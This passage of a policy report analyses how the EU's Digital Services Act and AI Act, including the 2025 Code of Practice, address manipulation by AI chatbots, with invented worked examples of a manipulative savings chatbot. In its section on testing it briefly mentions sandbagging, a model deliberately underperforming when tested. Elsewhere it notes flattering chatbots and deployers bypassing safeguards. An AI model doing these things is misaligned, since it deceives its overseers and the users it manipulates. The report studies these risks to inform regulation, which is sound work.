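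Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned the chatbot Grok as a potential risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", Article 34's term for systems connected to the service. X should have assessed it in either case, though the company might argue that Grok is a different service. If companies can decide which connected products count, they can leave the riskiest one out. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to define "related system".

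TikTok Lite was a favourable case for the Commission because the rewards programme was new and easy to switch off, and it is easy to prove that a document is missing. Grok had been part of X for more than a year when the Commission opened its case, and the harm had already happened. In both cases the Commission acted only after the launch, because the Act requires companies to assess risks beforehand but not to wait for approval.

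Article 34 also leaves unclear how the requirement would apply to gradual changes in a chatbot. A rewards programme is plainly a new function, but a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged chat window several times a year, and the article does not specify whether a more persuasive model counts as a new function with a "critical impact". The provider has to make that judgement first, possibly before it has measured how persuasive the new model is.

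### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these duties (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Designation does not mean that OpenAI has done anything wrong.

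OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million.

It was harder to settle whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT meets this definition because it answers questions partly by searching the web, and called it a "hybrid service".

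*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued for this view in detail before the designation. ChatGPT can look up live websites and link to them, and publishers can opt out of its results much as they opt out of Google's. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their own links, so the two kinds of service are converging. The phrase "any format" covers an answer in paragraphs as well as a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the Act regulates services according to the risks they create, and that excluding ChatGPT because of how it presents its results would leave those risks unaddressed.

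The search engine label is harder to justify when ChatGPT answers without searching, because it then relies on patterns learned in training, and nobody can trace the answer to a particular website. The Act's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to people who see information that the service has indexed, which fits such an answer poorly. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this objection too formal, because people use ChatGPT to get information whether or not it searches. Their reply is convincing when someone asks for the capital of Mongolia or the side effects of a drug, but less so when someone wants comfort after a divorce or help drafting a letter. Such conversations may give a chatbot more opportunity to influence people than a factual query does.

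Another objection is cost, which could discourage smaller competitors from growing. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform ranging from $150 million (the research arm of a technology industry association) to €260 million a year (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). The 45 million threshold limits the effect on smaller competitors, since a new chatbot does not face the duties until it is very popular.

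OpenAI's duties may depend heavily on whether the assessment must cover ordinary chat without search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", the term also in dispute over Grok. A practical reason for this reading is that ChatGPT searches automatically for some replies and not others, so one reply about an investment fund may draw on live websites and the next may not. An assessment limited to replies with search would then miss part of the conversation.

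Snapchat is a precedent for the narrower reading. The Commission designated its social networking functions, not its messaging service, even though both are in one app. OpenAI could argue that chat, too, is a separate service, and that its 159.1 million figure counts only people who used search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect supervision over the coming months to clarify such questions. They add that even under the narrower reading, OpenAI must examine how its model's design affects the answers in ChatGPT search, including which sources it selects and cites.

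The two readings would lead to different tests for persuasion. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI might check whether ChatGPT search sends voters to one-sided sources. Under the broad reading, it would also have to consider whether the chatbot changes voters' minds over a long conversation in which it never searches the web.

OpenAI will also have to assess its advertising system and keep a public archive of advertisements. Only weeks before the designation, it announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe.

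These duties might cover the savings chatbot if its developer built it as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has adapted for a particular task. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that custom GPTs give ChatGPT some features of an online platform, and that OpenAI should also assess the resulting risks. The duties would still not apply if the same chatbot were a small standalone app.

A Commission official told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the Commission's conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A chatbot's duties under the Digital Services Act therefore depend on the product around it, though its ability to persuade people may be the same. The AI Act regulates the underlying models, so the two laws overlap.

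### Whether the duty produces only paperwork

Critics object that companies that assess themselves will produce documents without changing their services much. Each company decides what to examine and how, and then judges its own performance. It also has little reason to be frank, because admitting to a serious unsolved problem invites an investigation, while a vague report may attract no attention.

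Meta's handling of scam advertisements supports the objection. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk they posed on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements generated billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to suggest falsely that those figures had profited from an investment, which is close to what the savings chatbot did. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

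*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) gives a more optimistic account, describing assessments as one part of a "virtuous loop" that can make platforms accountable for harm to society. On this view, a weak first report matters less because outsiders can criticise it and the next one should improve. The Act's three main ways to put pressure on a company are audits, access to data, and fines.

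One weakness of the audits is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor is the organisation the company contracts to do the audit. Article 37 of the *Digital Services Act* requires auditors to be independent and free of conflicts of interest, as Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* sets out. But the Act also lets them leave parts of a service unaudited if they explain why they could not examine them. Without an agreed measure of manipulation, auditors can more easily confirm that a company followed a procedure than that it reached the right answer. Meta's services were subject to yearly audits while the scam risk persisted.

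Outsiders with access to a company's data can test its conclusions without relying on its auditor. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and researchers will be able to make similar requests to OpenAI. Researchers can study a social network partly through its public posts, but conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private, so they would need vetted access to internal data. A company can ask the regulator to amend such a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. X was fined in December 2025 partly because it did not give researchers effective access to public data, eucrim reports.

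The best evidence against the paperwork objection is the Commission's fine of €200 million against the online marketplace Temu in May 2026. It was the first fine for a poor risk assessment, as the 2025 fine against X concerned other articles of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Temu for using general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The Commission relied partly on mystery shopping, in which investigators pose as customers, so it did not have to accept the company's description of the risk.

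Three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 contain similar complaints. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, covers the Temu decision and a case about children on Meta's services. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

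| Company and date | What the Commission found wrong with the assessment | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, first half of 2026 | It was "incomplete and arbitrary" and did not adequately consider outside evidence about users under 13 | Preliminary |
| Temu, 28 May 2026 | It described the whole sector and did not examine whether Temu's own recommender system promoted illegal products | Fine of €200 million |
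| TikTok, 6 November 2026 | It did not adequately analyse how the design of the feed could create or worsen harm | Preliminary |
| Meta, 3 December 2026 | It did not sufficiently examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly | Preliminary |

These cases give companies a clearer standard than the Board's overviews do. An assessment has to use evidence about the particular service, take independent research into account, and consider whether the company's own design causes the harm. The TikTok case is the most relevant to persuasion because it concerns how a personalised system affects people over time, even when individual videos may be harmless. TikTok had named some of these problems in its assessments, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, but the Commission found that it had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards.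 Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the findings to have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

A fine for a bad assessment does not by itself make the service safer, and Temu also had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan for correcting the breach. The Board then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission another month to decide, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). If Temu does not comply, the Commission can impose repeated penalty payments.

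The maximum fine is large enough to matter even to the richest companies. In February 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other design features were addictive. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine of 6% on that amount would be about $11 billion, though the Commission's actual fines have been far smaller.

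Political pressure may also affect enforcement. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company. The Commission said it was ready to defend its position in court. Verfassungsblog considers it a weakness that the Commission, a political body that also handles trade disputes with the United States, is the sole enforcer of these duties. An independent agency might resist such pressure more easily.

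Enforcement is also slow. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, and the one into scam advertisements on Meta's platforms took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. If OpenAI files a poor assessment of ChatGPT in January 2027 and the Commission opens a case that summer, a fine might not follow until 2029. If publication takes as long as it did for the first services, the public might not see the assessment until about April 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model it assessed.

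## How manipulation by general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The AI Act requires companies to assess manipulation before release if they design AI systems to influence votes or develop the most capable general-purpose models. The first duty depends on the system's purpose, while the second depends on what the model can do, whatever its developer intends. Lawmakers wrote the election rule into the Act itself but left the list of risks that general-purpose model developers must assess to the Code of Practice. Manipulation was on that list from the first draft, though the definition of manipulation changed in every version and some participants wanted to make assessing it optional.

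### Systems designed to influence votes

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, in eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and border control. Point 8(b) covers AI systems whose purpose is to affect the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but before one goes on sale, the provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check that the system meets the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight.

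The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for point 8(b). The provider must intend the system to influence an election or voters' behaviour, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The system can meet these conditions without changing any votes, and regardless of whether a party, a candidate or an advocacy group uses it. Voting behaviour includes turnout, so a chatbot designed to persuade a rival's supporters to stay at home would count. A provider's advertising can also be evidence of its intention.

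Point 8(b) covers a chatbot that a political party commissions to talk to voters about housing and steer them towards its candidate. It also covers apps that use AI to match voters with parties and software that targets political advertisements, but not software that schedules rallies or counts ballots. The Commission also excludes a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review, even though voters may later read the slogans, because the tool only helps prepare the campaign and does not deliver the message.

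A provider can claim an exemption for an otherwise high-risk system if the system only does a minor task, such as checking the tone of a campaign text that a person has already written. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as many tools for targeting political advertisements do.

### When a general chatbot stays out

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use a general-purpose one that its provider did not design for elections. The European Commission would apply point 8(b) only to systems directed at electoral influence, not to those "incidentally capable of it". The point would therefore not cover a social network's ordinary recommender system, even if that system affects political opinions.

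A general-purpose chatbot stays out if it has "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. The Commission's two examples are a chatbot that clearly tells users it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral facts about elections, such as how to register, where to vote and where to find the parties' official websites.

This test fits awkwardly with the requirement of intention. If a provider has no electoral purpose, its chatbot should be outside point 8(b) whether or not it has safeguards. The draft seems to imply that an authority could treat missing safeguards as a sign of intention.

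The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) makes a similar criticism in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). EPD interprets the draft to mean that a general chatbot without a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool. It welcomes this but finds the rule "somewhat buried" and its reach unclear, so it wants the Commission to state when general chatbots are covered and which safeguards are enough. EPD had earlier warned that the intention requirement would keep almost every system out of the high-risk category, and it found the draft much broader than expected. It also wants point 8(b) to cover recommender systems that companies adjust to promote or suppress electoral content, and voter analysis that feeds directly into targeted messages.

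The safeguards in the Commission's examples may not stop much political persuasion. A chatbot could refuse to recommend any party and still spend an hour arguing against one party's immigration policy. Hackenburg and colleagues measured shifts in opinion on political issues, which a chatbot could produce without giving voting advice.

The high-risk rules will apply to standalone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into other products from August 2028, according to EPD. These dates follow an agreement in principle of 7 May 2026 to defer the original deadlines substantially, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines were still a draft in early September 2026, when EPD expected the Commission to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

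Even with clear guidelines, the developer of the party's housing chatbot may be unable to change how it argues, because the chatbot is probably built on another company's model. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, points out that a high-risk system's provider only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. CDT concludes that this duty will not cover risks that come from the underlying model. Finding those risks would require someone to examine the model itself.

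### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", regardless of the provider's purpose. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Article 51 determines which models are covered. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since this is difficult to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

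A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it is trained on). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

This model would be just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

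Training compute is a rough indicator of general ability and does not measure persuasion. A developer could make a model more manipulative with extra training that hardly changed the total. The threshold may also cover more models as computing becomes cheaper. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

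Article 3(65) defines the risks that providers of these models must assess. A systemic risk has three elements:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
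- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it.

The last element is easy to picture with manipulation. If a model tends to invent deadlines when told to sell something, and 500 companies use it in sales chatbots, all 500 products may have the same fault.

The Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention manipulation. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including harm to democratic processes, discrimination, loss of privacy and the facilitation of disinformation. Disinformation is the closest of these to manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate someone with true statements. The Act leaves it to the Code of Practice to identify the types of systemic risk in more detail.

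### How the Code's definition changed

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and the process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Torchio and Goodgeri's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025). The experts published three drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the drafts' dates.

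| Version | Name of the risk | Place on the list | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Fifth of six | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation or disinformation, such as election interference |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Third of five | Large-scale manipulation that puts fundamental rights or democratic values at risk |
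| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Third of four | Distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions likely to cause significant harm on a large scale |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Fourth of four | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

Signatories must assess every risk on the main list, so the order matters little, and the changes to the definition matter more. Manipulation moved up in the second draft because the drafters moved loss of human oversight down and merged automated AI research into it.

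Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* reports that the first draft called the risk "persuasion and manipulation", with election interference as the example. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* adds that the risk extended to disinformation. Under this wording, large-scale honest persuasion might have counted as a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed "persuasion" from the name of the risk and added "harmful". The drafters explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves and that many are also needed for beneficial uses. Persuasion stayed in the document as a capability from which risks might arise. The drafters also published the practical considerations they used to choose risks, such as whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a model's provider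 could meaningfully assess it. The examples were still mostly political, including coordinated campaigns that distort public debate, so the savings chatbot would have fitted this definition poorly.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* brought the definition close to the ban in Article 5. The model had to enable a distortion of behaviour that led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made and was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The draft now mentioned large-scale fraud, which would fit the savings chatbot, and the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. It also included the capability and the propensity to manipulate, particularly over several exchanges in one conversation.

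The third draft also contained a guide for deciding whether the risk existed. Providers had to assume it did unless they could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a system built on the model could use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Few providers of a capable chatbot could have ruled this out, since almost any such model can write a convincing lie if someone gets round its safeguards. The guide would have made the risk very hard to dismiss, even though the definition beside it set a high threshold for harm.

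The final Code omits both this guide and the requirement of significant harm. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. The drafters also restored the reference to democratic processes, which the third draft had moved to a list of optional risks.

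The word "beliefs" considerably broadens the provider's duty. Suppose a model slightly shifted a million people's opinions on a tax without their noticing or suffering any loss. Under the third draft, the provider could have argued that nobody had made a harmful decision, but the final Code would require it to consider this case, which the ban in Article 5 probably does not cover.

The word "strategic" may exclude some harm, however. A chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with whatever they say can mislead them without anyone planning it. Torchio and Goodgeri note that such conversations have sometimes led to delusions and even self-harm. They point to another part of the Code, which requires signatories to examine whether further risks, including risks to mental health, are systemic. A provider might have to deal with a flattering chatbot under that requirement.

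The definition also does not specify which situations providers should test. The signatories' taskforce has since discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

The main list mattered because, as CDT explains, the third draft required providers to define levels of risk for each selected risk, including a level they would consider unacceptable, but not for the optional risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had selected and did not have to look for any it had omitted.

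Participants wanted opposite changes to the list. Torchio and Goodgeri report that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign, and US officials also tried to influence the text. Civil society groups objected to the second draft's division into main and optional risks because they saw no basis for it in the Act. In the third draft, the drafters moved illegal discrimination to the optional list.

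Much of the dispute was about the words "specific to" in Article 3(65). On a narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it comes from abilities that the most advanced models have and other models lack. Suppose a cheap older model can move opinion by 10 points and a new one by 12. Most of the danger would exist without the new model, so a special duty on its provider would make little sense. The case for the duty would be much stronger if the older model could move opinion by only 2 points.

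Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) made a similar argument against the third draft. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models, many of them free to download. It saw no convincing evidence that state-of-the-art performance played a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. It also complained that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It argued that without an established scientific method, small developers could not show they had done the assessment properly, while rich companies could always produce results that looked relevant. It suggested moving manipulation, loss of control, and the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review.

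The complaint about definitions was somewhat overstated, because the third draft defined harmful manipulation and referred to the Commission's guidelines on the ban. But a provider still had to decide what counted as significant harm on a large scale, so Hugging Face's concern about discretion was reasonable. Its evidence is less persuasive now because it concerned misinformation on platforms, whereas the 2026 experiment tested direct conversation and found that frontier systems outperformed expert human persuaders. That experiment does not establish whether the risk is specific to frontier models, since smaller models can also be persuasive.

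CDT rejected the narrow reading. It argued that the drafters had added a requirement to the Act by making providers trace each risk to the abilities that set the model apart, even after the model had proved powerful enough to qualify. CDT thought crossing the threshold should be enough to justify examining a model's effects on fundamental rights. It cited recital 111, which describes the thresholds as strong predictors of a model's systemic risks, and the Act's statement that systemic risks increase with reach as well as capability. A model that companies build into thousands of products can make an existing problem much larger even if it has no new abilities.

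CDT was mainly defending the assessment of discrimination and privacy, since manipulation was still on the list. The same reasoning would support keeping manipulation there even if small models turned out to be as persuasive as large ones. A small model with few users might have the same effect per conversation, but it would have far fewer conversations.

CDT also disputed the drafters' claim that other laws could deal better with the risks they had made optional. It noted that not every provider of these models has a duty to assess risks under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's designation under that law has since narrowed this gap, but a company that only supplies models to other businesses still has no such duty.

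The wording of Article 3(65) favours the narrow reading. Reach is one way a risk can have a significant impact, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. However, "specific to" could also cover a risk that grows substantially as models improve, even if it can exist without those capabilities. Manipulation fits this reading more easily.

The experts who led the drafting took a fairly narrow view of the duties but kept manipulation on the list. In their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called specificity the core of the definition and asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

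The final Code is a compromise. A signatory must always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without first having to show that manipulation is specific to its model. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes. These other risks count as systemic only if they are specific to high-impact capabilities. Whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach is only a contributing factor.

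Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the final version for abandoning the tiers. The tier labels are gone, but a provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, which it cannot do for manipulation. Torchio and Goodgeri want the AI Office to add discrimination when it reviews the Code, by 2027 at the latest.

The compromise binds only companies that sign the Code. Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, so a company that has not signed must still assess systemic risks, but it could argue that manipulation is not one of them. That argument would be stronger if smaller models proved almost as persuasive as its own. The AI Office could disagree, and the dispute might end in court. Torchio and Goodgeri reported in September 2025 that only one of the largest companies had refused to sign.

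## What the 2025 Code of Practice requires, step by step

Providers that sign the Code's safety chapter make ten commitments, which the Code divides into numbered measures and explains further in four appendices. For harmful manipulation, the provider must work out how the harm could happen, test the model, compare the result with a limit it set itself, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the full text.

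### The definition in Appendix 1.4

The definition covers risks from "enabling" manipulation, so the model does not need an aim of its own if the person or company using it supplies the plan. This makes the word "strategic" easier to satisfy than it may appear. The company behind the savings chatbot, for example, wrote instructions to get its commission, and the model only had to carry them out.

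The manipulation must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The Code does not specify how large a population must be or define high-stakes decision-makers. The 40,000 users of the savings chatbot might not be enough, but the users of 500 similar chatbots built on the same model probably would be. High-stakes decision-makers presumably include people such as ministers, generals and central bankers, since changing one such person's mind can affect millions of others.

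The Code covers distortion through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Its glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it does not define persuasion, manipulation or distortion. Suppose a health ministry uses a model to persuade five million people to get vaccinated. The provider would have to argue that this planned persuasion of a large population is not a "distortion" because the ministry is open about its aim and gives relevant reasons. That argument seems right, but the Code has no test for distinguishing such a campaign from a manipulative one.

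The definition mentions long conversations and hidden influence after the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum, so a provider must consider both and look beyond them. The definition also refers to "significantly enhancing" capabilities for persuasion and deception, which implies a comparison, but the Code does not specify the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because, in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o looked far more persuasive when compared with no persuasion than when compared with a short written message.

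The definition does not mention financial loss or emotional dependence on a chatbot, and it sets no minimum level of harm. However, under a recital, signatories should resolve doubts about the list of risks by considering how probable and severe the harm is, and a later measure requires them to estimate both. Hacker and colleagues point out that harmful manipulation is almost the only place where the four listed risks touch on fundamental rights. They describe the list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who were equally concerned about rights.

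The Code's definition and the ban on manipulation in Article 5 cover different cases. If a chatbot uses a false story about inheritance tax to make an elderly man sign away his house, the ban probably applies, but the case falls outside the Code's definition, which covers only the manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. If a lobbyist uses a model for several weeks to give a finance minister a subtly one-sided picture of a bank, until she drops her plan to regulate it, the Code's definition fits well, but the ban may not apply because it requires significant harm. According to the text from the Council of the European Union, the July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left the ban on manipulation unchanged.

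### The framework and the risk scenarios

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, its standing policy for assessing models. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards needed at each, and a forecast of when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must review the framework at least once a year.

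Measure 2.1 automatically includes harmful manipulation among the risks a provider must assess. Measure 2.2 then requires risk scenarios describing how the harm could happen. The provider decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are "appropriate". The developer of the model behind the savings chatbot might describe a financial company that tells its chatbot to push a risky product. It might also describe a foreign government that runs thousands of fake accounts, each arguing with voters for weeks before an election.

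These choices affect how hard the tests are, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who would misuse it in the scenario. A financial company might only write clever instructions, but a government could retrain the model on thousands of successful conversations, and testers in that scenario would have to attempt something similar. A provider that imagines only unskilled wrongdoers can therefore run easier tests.

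The Code lists many possible sources of risk, such as a capability to persuade or a tendency to deceive, but does not specify which sources belong to which of the four risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) therefore used a team of experts to match them. The team took harmful manipulation to mean large-scale deception, political interference and social destabilisation. Under that definition, the savings chatbot would be a marginal case at best, but another team could reasonably focus its tests on consumer fraud.

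### Gathering information and testing the model

Measure 3.1 requires providers to collect information that does not come from testing the model. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, studies of other models on the market, expert interviews, and surveys of the public, including vulnerable groups. For the savings scenario, a provider might study fraud statistics and interview people who have lost money to high-pressure sales.

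Measure 3.2 requires tests that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice providers already accept. The Code's examples include sets of questions, simulations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model's help. Providers must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. None of the listed methods is compulsory, so a provider could test persuasion on simulated people if it could defend the results as state of the art.

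The tests may examine the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. Affordances are what the model's set-up allows it to do, such as searching the web or sending emails. For harmful manipulation, the rule on risk tiers, described below, requires a measure of capability. Measuring only how often the model uses manipulative techniques would therefore not be enough, although the words "and/or" suggest that it would.

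Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate within the experiment, which usually means enough participants and a proper comparison. The results must also be a good guide to what happens outside the experiment, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. For persuasion, it may be hardest to show that results hold outside the experiment. A paid participant who discusses tax policy with an unfamiliar chatbot for ten minutes is in a very different position from someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year. The Code suggests documenting such differences, but this does not show how large the effect on the long-term user would be.

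Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do. They may give it more computing time, better tools or extra training, and they must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it is being tested. As appropriate, they get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses to sell the fund may still be very good at selling it once someone has removed the refusal.

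Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, and an experiment with that design would use up that minimum before anyone had analysed the data.

### From a test result to an estimate of harm

Measure 3.3 requires the provider to use its scenarios to model how the AI's abilities could lead to harm, and Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Both steps are needed because an attitude change of 6 or 12 points is not in itself a risk.

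This calculation for the savings scenario uses invented figures. The provider expects financial companies to hold 500,000 sales conversations through its model. It assumes that in 30% of them the companies bypass its safeguards, and that these conversations lead 15 more people in every 100 to buy a risky fund. Each buyer loses €2,000 if the fund collapses.

500,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 × €2,000 = €45 million

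If the provider puts the chance of a collapse at 10%, it estimates a 10% chance of losing €45 million. Only the figure of 15 in 100 could come from a persuasion experiment. The others are assumptions about customers and markets. Doubling the assumed share of conversations that escape the safeguards, for example, would double the estimated loss. The provider must describe the results of its modelling and explain its assumptions to the AI Office, which could then question each figure.

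The Code also accepts rougher estimates, such as "moderate" or "unlikely, but with high impact". This is sensible for election interference, since a euro figure for a swayed election would mean very little. But a company may find it easier to defend a vague word than a number that someone can check.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the provider sets the standard it will use to judge the risk. For risks outside its main list of four, the Code allows other acceptance criteria, such as structured expert judgement, if tiers are unsuitable. Harmful manipulation is on that list, so the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

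This is the Code's most demanding rule for persuasion. A provider cannot write that it will "carefully consider" manipulation before each release, and it cannot rely solely on how well its model behaves under ordinary instructions. It may add propensity to a tier's definition, but this can make the tier looser or stricter. For example, a model that moves opinion by 12 points but rarely lies would reach a tier defined as "10 points", but not one defined as "10 points, with false statements in at least 5% of replies".

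Because the Code requires a tier that the provider's models have not yet reached, a provider whose model reaches the highest tier must write a new one, along with the safeguards it would need there. The Code does not fix where the tiers lie, so a provider could set its next tier at 40 points, which its models might never reach. The main protection is that the provider must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office reads the justification. If the provider later moves a tier, it must record how and why.

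*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for demanding measurable tiers and quantitative indicators without enough guidance on turning them into a working system. This is a particular problem for persuasion, which providers have no agreed unit for measuring. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, raise the related concern that the wide discretion the AI Act's codes and standards give providers could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own with little supervision. But if the drafters had fixed a number in July 2025, every provider would have had to use it even if later experiments showed it was wrong.

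When the provider compares its model with the tiers, it must add a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and people who get round the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code gives no formula. A recital cites the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Persuasion is probably one of them, which would favour a larger margin.

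### An invented release decision

Suppose the provider of the model behind the savings chatbot has set a tier at 10 points of attitude change, compared with a control group. Its framework requires extra safeguards once a cautious estimate reaches that level. The provider then accepts the risk only if the estimate with those safeguards in place is below 10.

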